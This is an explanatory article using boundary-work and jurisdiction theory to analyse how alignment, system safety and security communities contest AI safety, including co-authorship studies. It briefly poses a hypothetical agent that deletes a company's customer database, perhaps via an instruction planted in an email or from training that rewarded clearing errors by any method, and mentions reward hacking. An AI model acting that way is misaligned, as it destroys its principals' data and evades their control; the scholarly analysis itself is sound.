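# Boundary disputes between AI safety, alignment and security engineering communities

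## What are boundary-work and professional jurisdiction?

Boundary disputes in AI safety are disagreements among expert groups about whose job it is to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing harm, and whose methods count. At least three groups say they do this work: alignment researchers, system safety engineers and security engineers. Members of each sometimes deny that the others are doing it, even though all three groups are trying to prevent the same accidents.

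Two sociological theories help to explain the pattern. Thomas Gieryn's theory of boundary-work (1983) is about how experts publicly describe their field to set it apart from rivals. Andrew Abbott's theory of jurisdiction (1988) is about how a group wins and keeps the recognised right to define and handle a kind of problem.

### The groups and their terms

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals or values that people intend. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) places them in a tradition that began with philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about risks to human survival. System safety engineers find hazards in whole systems and reduce the risk from them. Their discipline is older, with roots in aviation, rail and nuclear power. Security engineers protect systems and data against adversaries.

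System safety engineers, security engineers and alignment researchers can explain the same incident differently and all be right. Suppose a company gives an AI agent (a model that can take actions on computers) access to its servers, and the agent deletes the customer database. A system safety engineer would look for the hazard, meaning a state of the system that can lead to harm, whatever its cause. Here the hazard might be an agent with the power to delete, nobody checking its commands and no backup out of its reach. A security engineer would start from a threat model, a statement of who might attack the system, with what means and for what purpose, and would ask whether an outsider had planted an instruction in an email that the agent read. An alignment researcher would ask whether the agent was misaligned, meaning that it pursued something its developers or users did not intend. Training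 might, for example, have rewarded it for making error messages go away by any method that worked.

In ordinary engineering use, safety means freedom from unacceptable harm, and security means protection against people who intend harm. Both words become less precise when applied to AI. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, observe that people sometimes use "AI safety" and "AI security" interchangeably, which they say causes a good deal of confusion. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, think most researchers would accept a broad definition of AI safety as any work aimed at reducing harm from AI, but find that the same researchers often talk and act as though the field were narrower. "AI safety" is therefore a contested label, and it helps to ask which sense a speaker has in mind.

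### Boundary-work

Philosophers spent more than a century looking for the feature that separates science from everything else. Auguste Comte proposed reasoning and observation. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, the requirement that some possible observation could refute the theory. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed to social norms such as organised scepticism. By the early 1980s some scholars had concluded that the search had failed.

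Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, observed that people routinely separate science from non-science in practice. School administrators included chemistry in the curriculum but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funded some physicists but no psychics. Because jobs and money depended on these decisions, Gieryn set aside the question of what science essentially is and asked how scientists draw the boundary and what they gain by it.

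Gieryn used the term "boundary-work" to describe how scientists attribute selected characteristics to science (to its practitioners, methods, stock of knowledge, values or organisation) to build a social boundary that excludes some other activity. They do this mostly in front of the public and its political authorities. Science has many characteristics, some of which conflict, so a speaker can select the ones that contrast best with the current rival. Gieryn compares this to the use of a literary foil, as when readers understand Holmes better because Watson is beside him.

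The best illustration of boundary-work is John Tyndall, who followed Michael Faraday at the Royal Institution in London and lectured there to the public. Scientists in Victorian Britain had few posts and poor facilities, and Tyndall wanted to improve both. He had to compete with the churches, which had authority over how people explained nature. When cattle plague struck in 1865 and cholera in 1866, the response included national days of prayer. He also faced competition from engineers and craftsmen, who had produced the steam engine and the telegraph without much visible help from scientists, so it was not obvious why the public should pay for research.

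When Tyndall contrasted science with religion, he described science as practical because it gave the nation useful knowledge, while religion offered comfort. He also called science empirical and sceptical, because scientists checked their theories against observed facts and respected no other authority.

When Tyndall contrasted science with mechanics, he described it differently, as theoretical work that sought the unseen causes behind observed facts, while practical men stopped at trial and error. He told a Glasgow audience in 1876 that brewers had learned from long experience the conditions for good beer but not the reasons, and so could not explain why a batch went sour. He also now argued that science did not need to be useful, because it was a form of culture and mental discipline, like reading the *Iliad*. This gave him a separate case for government grants, since politicians such as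 Gladstone could reply to any promise of industrial benefits that industrialists should pay for the research themselves.

Gieryn thinks Tyndall's campaign seems to have helped increase public money for civil research, which reached £2 million by 1914, or 3.6 percent of civil spending. But the evidence shows that the increase followed the campaign more than that the campaign caused it. Tyndall also lost some contests. As scientific adviser to the Board of Trade on lighthouses, he accused the Board's engineers of closing their minds to new ideas and resigned in protest in 1882, and the Board took the engineers' advice.

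Gieryn names three occasions when boundary-work is likely. One is expansion, when a group wants authority over a domain that another group holds, as Tyndall did.

Boundary-work can also serve monopolization, when some members of a field want to push out others who claim the same title. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists did this to the phrenologists, who judged character from the bumps on a person's skull. George Combe, the city's leading phrenologist, invited audiences to observe nature and judge for themselves. The anatomists and their allies answered that only trained people could assess such claims. Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science did not give him a section for phrenology. The boundary excluded phrenologists more effectively than their ideas, some of which physiological psychologists later adopted.

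The remaining occasion is the protection of autonomy, when a profession wants to avoid outside control and blames bad consequences on others. In 1982 US officials feared that the Soviet military was profiting from American research, and the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers at one optics meeting. A National Academy of Sciences panel replied that basic university research was a very small part of the problem, and placed responsibility for the leaks on equipment purchases, espionage and companies that broke the law. Yet when the subject was funding, the same panel treated technology as a product of science, reminding legislators that American technological leadership rested on basic science.

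Gieryn warns against reading all this as hypocrisy. No one can accuse Tyndall, the anatomists or the panel of "bad faith", he writes, because science really is both pure and applied, theoretical and empirical. Because of such tensions, members of a field can honestly describe it in several ways, and their interests guide which description they choose. Explaining the choice by interests alone requires assuming that the public is gullible and scientists are cynical. But interests still belong in the explanation, because scientists compete for power and money like everyone else.

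Gieryn expected to find the same style in disputes between disciplines and specialties within science, so the theory can also be applied to AI. A researcher at an AI company might tell a funder that alignment is a new science with its own problems, and tell a regulator that existing engineering practice already covers most of it. Both statements could be sincere and largely accurate.

### Jurisdiction

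Boundary-work mostly concerns what people say, whereas Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) focuses more on who ends up doing the work. In it, jurisdiction is the link between a profession and its tasks, and professions compete for those links much as species compete for niches.

In *Professionalism and the Future of Librarianship*, Abbott (1998) told an audience of librarians that "there is no escalator" carrying an occupation to the status of law or medicine. The older view was that an occupation became a profession by founding a school, then an association, and then adding examinations, a licence and a code of ethics. But a licence does not help an occupation much when new knowledge transforms its work or a neighbouring occupation takes part of that work away. In the United States of the early twentieth century, psychiatrists moved out of the mental hospitals and took over patients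 whom neurologists had been treating. Clergy helped to create social work, and the social workers then rejected them as amateurs. Accountants fought lawyers over tax advice. They also fought engineers for control of large manufacturing firms, but the sales departments won it.

On this account, professional work has three parts, which *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* lists as diagnosis, inference and treatment. *Muscling in and Making Space* (2025) quotes Abbott as saying that a profession uses its knowledge to "classify a problem, reason about it, and take action on it". For example, a doctor decides that a pain is cardiac and not muscular, reasons about what that implies for the patient, and prescribes a treatment.

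The deleted database shows why the first part matters so much. When managers classify the failure, they go a long way towards choosing who will fix it, even if nobody argues openly about whose field is better. If they classify it as an attack, the security team leads the response and the company filters what its agent reads. If they classify it as misalignment, the remedy is probably more training or a different model. If they see a badly designed system, they take away the agent's permissions and add a human check.

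Abbott held that only a body of abstract knowledge enables a group to redefine its problems and take over new ones. In his view, a licence or a code of ethics is not enough, since many occupations have one (beauticians have licences, and estate agents have codes of ethics). An essay on Abbott's work, *The professions as an object of study*, quotes his examples from medicine, which had recently taken over alcoholism, hyperactivity in children and obesity. *A Disputed Hegemony*, a history of neurosurgery in the Netherlands, describes the same strategy as redefining an existing problem so that it falls within one's own domain.

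Each of these groups can describe the others' problems in its own terms. A safety engineer can treat an attacker as one more cause of a hazard, since a hazard can have any cause. A security engineer can extend the threat model to include the AI system itself as an adversary. An alignment researcher can describe almost any bad outcome as a gap between what people intended and what the system did. *Mind the Gap!* describes AI security as a related field that adapts AI safety's concerns to present-day systems. Security engineers were dealing with adversaries long before anyone built a chatbot, and could easily describe AI safety as a related field that adapts security's concerns.

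#### Audiences

A group needs others to recognise its claim to jurisdiction. Abbott distinguishes three audiences for such claims, in the legal arena, the arena of public opinion and the workplace (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011, *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries*).

The dispute between American lawyers and accountants passed through more than one of them. Nnona (2006), in *Situating Multidisciplinary Practice Within Social History*, recounts how accountants, in a global push that began in the 1980s, tried to offer legal services through joint firms with lawyers. A rule of professional conduct stood in their way by barring lawyers from sharing fees with anyone outside the profession. A commission of the American Bar Association recommended changing the rule in July 2000, but the association's House of Delegates voted against it. State bars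 kept debating the change until the Enron scandal of late 2001 and the accounting scandals of the following year badly damaged the accountants' credibility with the public, which caused the bar authorities' activity to taper off.

Workplace practice can differ from legal and public claims about who does what. Between 1937 and 1944, American lawyers signed national agreements with collection agencies, insurance adjusters, trust companies, estate agents, accountants and other groups about who could do which work. Abbott (1986), in *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, gave these agreements little attention because they concerned legal and public claims and "really had little to do with workplace reality". Similarly, a standard or statute about AI that assigns a task to one group is good evidence of what that group managed to get written down, but much weaker evidence of who does the task.

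#### Settlements

Competing groups eventually reach an arrangement that Abbott calls a settlement. Each profession wants full control, but not all can have it, so most conflicts end in one of five limited settlements. Kroezen and colleagues apply Abbott's scheme to the prescribing of medicines, the source of most of the examples below.

| Settlement | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full jurisdiction | One profession controls the whole task | Doctors alone prescribe medicines, as they traditionally did |
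| Subordination | One profession controls the task and others work under it | Nurses prescribe under a doctor's supervision |
| Intellectual jurisdiction | One group controls the knowledge and lets others practise | A team writes a protocol for a condition, and nurses supply the medicine within its terms |
| Division of labour | Groups split the task into parts that depend on each other, with equal standing | A doctor makes the diagnosis, and a nurse then prescribes in consultation with the doctor |
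| Advisory jurisdiction | One group may interpret or partly modify what another does in its own domain | A hospital chaplain helps a patient to make sense of a treatment that the doctor decides |
| Client differentiation | Different groups serve different clients | Small businesses get market data from the local library, large retailers from consulting firms |

Subordination is the second-best outcome for the dominant group, and an advisory role is the weakest form of control. Two groups very rarely hold full and equal jurisdiction over the same task, but Kroezen and colleagues count nurses who prescribe independently, with a fair range of choice, as an example.

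Their review of 124 publications also gives reason to doubt the common assumption that the nature of a task determines who should do it. Writing a prescription is much the same act everywhere, yet nurses shared full jurisdiction with doctors in some of the countries studied and could prescribe only under strict conditions in others. Nurses seem to have gained more extensive rights where the pressure for change came from a wish for efficiency. So when someone says that a kind of AI failure "naturally" belongs to the security team, local history and incentives are worth examining as well as the failure itself.

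Professions also compete with organisations. Large hospitals, law firms and accounting firms hold expertise that no individual could supply, and Abbott points out that outsiders often control such organisations. This probably matters a great deal for AI, because the companies that build the systems employ many of the specialists. A company can assign a problem to one team by reorganising, without any profession having won the argument over who should handle it.

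### Keeping a say without having to solve the problem

For Abbott, a group that claims a problem also claims to be able to do something about it. *Jurisdictional Gerrymandering* (Zilberstein, 2026) describes AI developers who separate the two claims. It examines how practitioners building AI models for healthcare positioned their work in relation to health equity. They acknowledged that technology could not solve this problem and did not claim full authority over it, but they did not leave it to other fields either.

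Instead, the practitioners engaged in what Zilberstein calls jurisdictional gerrymandering, invoking the boundaries of their expertise selectively and in a different way for each aspect of a problem. They criticised jurisdiction over some aspects, projected it onto others and dissolved it elsewhere. By showing that they shared the moral aim, they kept their place among the people working on health equity, and nobody could hold them accountable for a solution. The problem could then still be used to justify new technical projects, whether or not any of them reduced it.

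In Abbott's terms, these practitioners kept a share of the diagnosis and avoided responsibility for the treatment. The finding comes from healthcare, and we would need separate evidence to show that people working on AI safety behave the same way. But a lab, a standards body or a research group can also gain standing by naming a grave risk while leaving open who is responsible if the harm occurs.

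### Limits of the method

Both theories grew out of older, more settled occupations, and they fit AI loosely in places. Nicholls (2025), in *Boundary work and social closure*, lists the usual ways professions keep others out, including registration, examinations and limited training places. The AI groups mostly lack these barriers, so people can call themselves alignment researchers without a licence.

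Abbott's theory fits fields without licences better than one might expect. He saw no sense in separating full professions from lesser ones, and described engineering and librarianship as loose federations that accept many kinds of credential. Such federations give up their monopoly but can absorb subfields that challenge them. There are informal barriers too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), drawing on a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, describes an AI safety community with close-knit networks and shared jargon that relies heavily on trust and reputation. Still, the lack of licences affects how groups can defend their territory. American lawyers could take unqualified competitors to court, while an alignment researcher cannot stop a security engineer from testing a model. Contests over AI are therefore likely to be more about definitions, budgets, hiring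 and committee seats.

People also belong to several of these groups at once. The same person may have trained in security, work on an alignment team and help to write a safety standard. It is safer to treat safety, alignment and security engineering as roles that people adopt in different settings than to read everything such a person says as a move by one side.

The theories are better at explaining disputes than at forecasting them. In a review titled *The system of professions*, Furness (2019) credits Abbott with showing where conflict will arise but finds no formula for weighing the many factors involved, so the outcome cannot be predicted. The concept of boundary-work has a related weakness in that every description of a field is selective, so a determined reader can find boundary-work in any paragraph. Gieryn answers this objection by comparing Tyndall's descriptions of science, which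 differed depending on whether he was contrasting it with religion or with mechanics. A single statement by an AI lab or a professional body, with no other statement to compare it with, is much weaker evidence of boundary-work.

The most important limit of boundary-work analysis is that showing a claim serves someone's interest does not show that it is false. The Edinburgh anatomists protected their reputations and their university's division of labour when they shut out the phrenologists, but they were also right that the bumps on a skull do not reveal a person's character. Gieryn likewise left it to the public and its legislators to judge whether the Academy panel's advice was good for national security. If security engineers say that alignment researchers neglect ordinary attackers, it is worth knowing that more security jobs would follow, but the claim should be judged by what alignment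 researchers test.

### What to look for in a document

- Which neighbouring group does the author use as a contrast, and would members of that group recognise the description?
- Does the same author or organisation describe the field differently to another audience, such as a funder or a regulator?
- Who gets to classify the failure, and which remedies does that classification rule out?
- Is the author claiming the diagnosis, the treatment or both, and who answers for it if the treatment fails?
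- Which settlement would follow if everyone agreed with the author, and is there evidence that people at work already follow it?
- What evidence would support the claim if somebody with nothing to gain had made it?

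## Which groups claim the safety of AI, and how separate are they?

Alignment researchers, system safety engineers and security engineers come from different traditions. They still publish in different places, draw on different funders and accept different kinds of proof. Nobody seems to have measured how often they work together. Researchers have instead measured the gap between AI safety and AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies bias, accountability and the social harms of AI. Two large studies found those two literatures far apart, though both studies probably exaggerate the distance.

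### Alignment researchers

Alignment started outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000, and many prominent researchers credit his writing with bringing them into the field, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. In 2003 Nick Bostrom published a thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips destroys humanity to get more material. Until recently most academics regarded such worries as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal.

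In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues turned part of the worry into a technical agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It set out five problems:

- **Negative side effects:** a system does damage that its instructions never mentioned.
- **Reward hacking:** a system gets a high score without doing what the score should measure.
- **Scalable oversight:** people have to supervise a system whose every action they cannot check.
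- **Safe exploration:** a system has to try new actions without causing harm.
- **Distributional shift:** conditions in use differ from those in training.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* links several of these problems to the older writing. For example, side effects correspond to the paperclip machine, and scalable oversight to the problem of supervising a superintelligence. But a computer scientist could work on any of the five problems without believing in superintelligence, which probably helped the field recruit.

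Much of the work now happens inside AI companies, which have the models and computing power and also control what their researchers publish. Transformer reports that firms such as DeepMind and OpenAI restricted publication from about 2022. A former OpenAI employee recalled a review process in which most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. Non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research offer more freedom, but they depend largely on donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The best-known donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI in under two years from January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

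Alignment researchers often publish on preprint servers or on two web forums, LessWrong and the more selective AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, a writer needs the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Most scrutiny therefore comes from quick, detailed discussion among people who already know the subject. This discussion can be very good, but it does little to help outsiders decide which results to believe.

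### System safety engineers

System safety engineers were assuring the safety of autonomous machines, such as systems that assist pilots, before machine learning became their main concern. Francis Rhys Ward, who had worked at the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, described the engineers' method in *A tale of two research communities* (2020). The engineers set safety requirements for a system, then use expert judgement, testing, formal checks and regulation to gather evidence that it meets them.

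Ward's examples illustrate how practical this work is. The paper *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* divides development into stages from data collection to operation and sets out what engineers should be able to show at each. York's online guidance covers topics such as analysing the hazards of a robot that works beside people. Johns Hopkins University has an institute for the same kind of work, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run a programme on it.

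The standard of proof is evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. This standard suits a robot arm in a factory better than a general-purpose model, because nobody can list in advance everything people will ask the model to do.

### Security engineers

Security engineering grew out of the protection of government, military and business computers, and it is by far the largest of the three professions. Companies treat it as an ordinary business expense. Its researchers present their work at academic conferences such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, and at hacker conventions such as DEF CON. They accept one working attack as proof that a system is vulnerable, but do not accept a thousand failed attacks as proof that it is secure.

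Machine learning gave security researchers new kinds of systems to attack. In the early 2000s, researchers studied how spammers reword messages to get past filters that learn from examples. By 2013, others had found that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify it. Work of this kind now has its own conference, Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML).

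Megan Stifel of the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organisation, recalls that when ChatGPT appeared, many in the cybersecurity community worried most about the security of AI laboratories and their models, and about the use of AI in attack and defence. In *Securing the Frontier*, Stifel treats loss of control, meaning a system that departs from its authorised limits, as a further concern that the new models of spring 2026 revived. Stifel proposes drawing on the security community's decades of experience, including candour about what has not worked, and using incentives to build security in from the start.

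### York's two communities

The York post is an early record of the dispute over the name. In August 2020 Ward wrote that "AI safety" meant different things to different people, and that two research communities were working on it. One was the safety engineers. The other, which Ward called the AI safety or longtermist community, studied the consequences of AI at least as capable as people. (Longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.) Ward hoped the two would learn from each other.

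Ward offered a DeepMind scheme as a possible bridge. It divides technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance. The two groups could easily misunderstand each other over "assurance", which in DeepMind's scheme means monitoring and controlling a system while it runs, but at York meant producing evidence that a system meets its requirements.

Ward's description still holds in part. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) found a similar split in American policy. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights drew on conventional safety science and aimed to keep the risks of normal use acceptably low, while California's bill SB 1047 focused on catastrophes. A model could therefore meet the standards of either document without meeting those of the other.

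Some evidence also suggests that the two communities' subjects have converged. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) mapped the terms that occur together in the titles and abstracts of peer-reviewed AI safety papers. One of the map's four clusters covered controlling agents safely under constraints. The paper treats the field as a natural extension of traditional technological safety. But many alignment researchers skip peer review, so a sample of peer-reviewed papers will tend to make the field look more like engineering than it is. Shared vocabulary is also weak evidence that people work together.

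Ward's claim that there were two communities has held up worst. Ward did not count security engineers, and mentioned ethics only near the end, as a source of further challenges. The contrast between present and future systems has also weakened. GPT-3 was new when Ward wrote, and alignment researchers now spend much of their time testing existing models. The remaining differences between the communities are mostly in training, funding and standards of proof.

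### Ahmed and colleagues on the culture of AI safety

The fullest outside study of the alignment community is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton University. An epistemic culture is a group's habits for producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding a small, close-knit community that Ahmed had known as a graduate student at Berkeley. The team wanted to know how the community's ideas were reaching the media and government.

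They examined four activities, which Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, listed when it announced a talk on the research:

- **Online community-building.** This covers web forums and career advice. The careers site 80,000 Hours, for instance, recommended work on catastrophic risk from AI as important, tractable and neglected, and listed jobs in it.
- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when very capable AI will arrive and what it might do, and short estimates make the rest of the work feel urgent.
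- **Research papers.** Researchers post work on the forums without peer review, and others build on it quickly.
- **Prize competitions.** A sponsor sets a question and pays for good answers, which gives outsiders a reason to take the question up.

The team argued that these activities reinforce one another. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they continue to shape how others think about AI.

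Ahmed criticizes the AI safety community for insularity and a lack of disclosure. Ahmed told Hendrix that colleagues had seen forum users advise one another to play down links to effective altruism, whereas industries such as tobacco have to declare the research they fund. In a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed added that the community defines its terms so loosely that it can rarely point to a measurable gain in safety. Computer scientists critical of the field had contrasted it with systems engineering, where people check that a specific aircraft is safe in a specific setting. Ahmed also thought that a "manufactured urgency" was drawing policymakers away from harms they could already address, yet found most of the people interviewed very earnest.

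A direct reply from the field is hard to find. The closest is what researchers told the publication Transformer in defence of the same habits. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a very long time at the frontier of AI. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said that hiring people he already knows is much easier than vetting strangers. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, with some overworked reviewers handing the job to ChatGPT. In 2023, researchers outside academia had given Krueger less flattering reasons, saying that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy.

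The defence of speed does not answer the complaint about disclosure. It has some force if dangerous systems are only a few years away, but mistakes as well as delays would then do more harm. Transformer's article concluded that insularity was depriving the field's ideas of scrutiny. Transformer's main funder also pays for much of the field, so this criticism is harder to dismiss as a rival's boundary-work.

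Ahmed's study also needs to be read with care. It appeared in a special issue whose contributors reviewed one another's papers, partly because earlier reviewers elsewhere had objected to work that criticised the field's power. The study is strong on how the community recruits and persuades people, but it doesn't establish whether the community's fears are justified. Ahmed considered those fears largely speculative in early 2024. By 2026 Stifel, a security specialist, was discussing loss of control as something to prepare for.

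### How far apart are AI safety and AI ethics?

AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. Its researchers tend to trace a failure to the society that produced the data and the system, where an alignment researcher might look for a badly specified objective. Its two main conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), were both founded in 2018. The broad definition of AI safety discussed in *What Is AI Safety?* includes the field, but narrower definitions leave it out.

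According to *Mind the Gap!*, two arguments keep AI ethics and AI safety apart. Ethics researchers complain that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from helping people whom AI is already harming. Safety researchers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. The first argument is about priorities and the second is about what counts as a usable answer, so more evidence about AI would not fully settle either.

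#### Who writes papers with whom

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who wrote *Mind the Gap!*, tried to measure the result. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and assigned them to fields as follows:

1. They wrote lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one.
2. A language model read each title and abstract and judged whether the main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.
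3. They scored each paper by dividing its safety matches by all its matches. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything between meant mixed.
4. They scored authors in the same way from their combined papers.

By this method, 44.6 percent of papers were pure safety, 45.9 percent pure ethics and 9.5 percent mixed. Roytburg and Miller then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Among the remaining 4,564 people, 83.1 percent of links joined two authors in the same field.

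The scoring could inflate that figure. A paper that matches only one keyword can never count as mixed, because its score has to be 0 or 1. The language model also had to choose safety, ethics or neither, with no option for both, so it may have discarded some of the papers that connect the fields.

The third problem seems the most serious. Authors get their labels from their papers, so two people who write a paper together share part of their label. For someone with two papers, one joint paper can supply half of the label. Co-authors' labels would therefore agree to some extent even if the fields were not divided. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks with randomly shuffled author labels, but shuffling removes the link between labels and papers, so the comparison cannot correct for this.

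The headline finding is also hard to reconcile with the category of mixed authors, who made up 51 percent of the network. The published percentages are consistent with each other only if the calculation put everyone into one of two groups. *Mind the Gap!* describes the 83.1 percent as collaborations between people focused exclusively on safety or on ethics, which cannot be right if half the people in the network had published work that matched both lists.

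Its other well-known finding is that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, but the detailed results give this figure for authors. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was 86.4 percent, so almost all of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect everybody, and very little from a divide between safety and ethics.

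A better test is to measure the share of author pairs connected by a chain of at most five co-authorships. Such chains connected 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5 percent expected if the labels were assigned at random. This suggests a real but moderate separation. However, only 15.0 percent of pairs within ethics were connected, so a typical ethics researcher was slightly easier to reach from safety than from elsewhere in ethics.

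*Mind the Gap!* acknowledges that different categories could give different numbers, and that co-authorship doesn't capture influence through reading and citation. It also covers only twelve conferences, which excludes preprints and forum posts, where much alignment research appears. People in any speciality mostly write with one another, so a comparison with two other specialities, such as computer vision and robotics, would help a great deal.

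#### Who discusses whom

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) avoided the keyword problem by sorting papers by source. The 1,775 ethics papers came from FAccT and AIES. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model then scored how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two.

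The study classed 95.4 percent of the papers as disengaged from the other field. Of the remaining 163, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without really connecting them, 59 built something in common, and 32 attacked the other field's framing. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack, but only 1.48 percent of them did. The public quarrel between the fields therefore barely appears in their research.

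Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they scored papers only on whether they discuss the other field in any depth. Silence is weaker evidence of a divide than refusal, because someone who writes about the inner workings of a neural network may have no reason to mention hiring discrimination. The papers were also difficult to score. The two researchers checked 272 themselves and at first agreed with the model's scores only moderately (0.48 and 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and revised some of their own judgements, so the later figures are not independent.

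The same study found many shared problems, including unreliable benchmarks, models that nobody can interpret, weak governance and malicious use. Together, the two studies suggest that researchers in safety and ethics often study related problems, seldom discuss one another's work and write papers together somewhat less often than chance would predict. Neither study supports the stronger claim that these are separate communities connected by only a few people.

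### Has anyone measured the gap between safety and security?

A comparable study of safety and security is hard to find, and the existing data would not be enough for one. Roytburg and Miller told their language model that a paper on protecting systems from traditional cybersecurity threats was not AI safety. Yet their safety keywords included "jailbreaking", "prompt injection" and "red teaming", all of which security researchers study. They also included SaTML, the machine learning security conference, and kept 112 of its 130 papers. Their method therefore counted many people who attack AI models as safety or ethics researchers and left out most other security researchers.

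Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh likewise treat attacks on models as part of AI safety. In their data, about a fifth of the disengaged papers deal with robustness against attack, the technical work closest to security, but none of the 59 papers that bridge safety and ethics or the 32 confrontational papers do.

Claims that safety and security people never talk to each other will be based on anecdotes until somebody measures the separation properly. That would mean starting from the security conferences and labeling people by something other than their joint papers, such as their training or job title. The study would also have to include system safety engineers, whose distance from the other two groups is just as uncertain.

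## What counts as AI safety?

Researchers disagree about how broad the field of AI safety is. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend one of the broadest definitions, which they call the Safety Conception. Under it, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems.

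Harding and Kirk-Giannini count work as AI safety if it aims to reduce harm from AI, whatever the size of the harm or the method used. A failed attempt to reduce harm therefore counts, but a commercial upgrade that happens to prevent accidents does not. Their definition also excludes much other work on AI and values, including questions about who may legitimately hold power, justice for people whom a system has already harmed, and research on how AI could help people flourish.

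### The definition researchers accept and the one they use

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in four steps that many researchers would accept this definition but work with a narrower one:

1. When researchers describe the field in general terms, they describe it as harm reduction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for example, was about "unintended and harmful behavior" in real systems, and the US AI Safety Institute spoke of mitigating the risks of advanced AI.
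2. Such a description covers algorithmic bias, misinformation, loss of privacy and the concentration of power in private hands.
3. In practice, researchers and organisations often treat these topics as marginal, or as somebody else's field.
4. So the concept that guides how they use the term is narrower than the one they think they are using.

Philosophers call the concept people say they use "manifest" and the one that guides their behaviour "operative". A manager might sincerely say that the firm hires based on talent but hire only from two universities.

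The third step is the easiest to dispute, because the evidence for it is largely more self-descriptions. The AI Alignment Forum says that it exists mainly because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced, and one influential paper defined its subject "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". But emphasising those risks doesn't exclude others, and a forum's description of its own speciality need not apply to the whole field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also read the researcher Richard Ngo's phrase "AGI safety" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) as another name for AI safety, but Ngo may have meant only part of it.

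More recent evidence supports them better, at least for companies. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which examines where research on race and AI gets classified, adopts the definition it finds dominant in the safety frameworks of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. That definition covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction, and catastrophic risk. Research on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless a paper studies bias mainly as a frontier safety problem.

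### Two narrower definitions

Harding and Kirk-Giannini blame two habits for the gap. One is defining AI safety by catastrophic harm from future systems, a view they call the Catastrophic Conception. In 2024, for example, a group that included several prominent AI researchers described "the AI safety problem" as the possibility that very advanced systems could permanently disempower humanity or threaten its survival.

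The other habit is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which they call the Engineering Conception. Everyone in this dispute wants less harm, so the label is informative only if it refers to engineers' methods of identifying hazards, estimating how likely they are and managing the risk. Testing how a model performs on unfamiliar inputs would then count as AI safety. Nick Bostrom's argument that acquiring resources would be useful to machines with very different goals would not, nor would a proposal to license models based on the computing power used in training. Many writers make only the weaker claim that AI developers should learn from safety engineers, which is compatible with the broad definition.

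Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which definition would be best. They judge each definition by how well it explains why the field's typical projects belong together and how well it helps to reduce harm.

Supporters of a broad definition of AI safety point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and that a technique for interpreting a model works the same way whatever harm the researcher fears. When a language model writes hate speech or instructions for a bomb, both come from the text it learned from. They argue that a definition separating these two problems would hide what they have in common.

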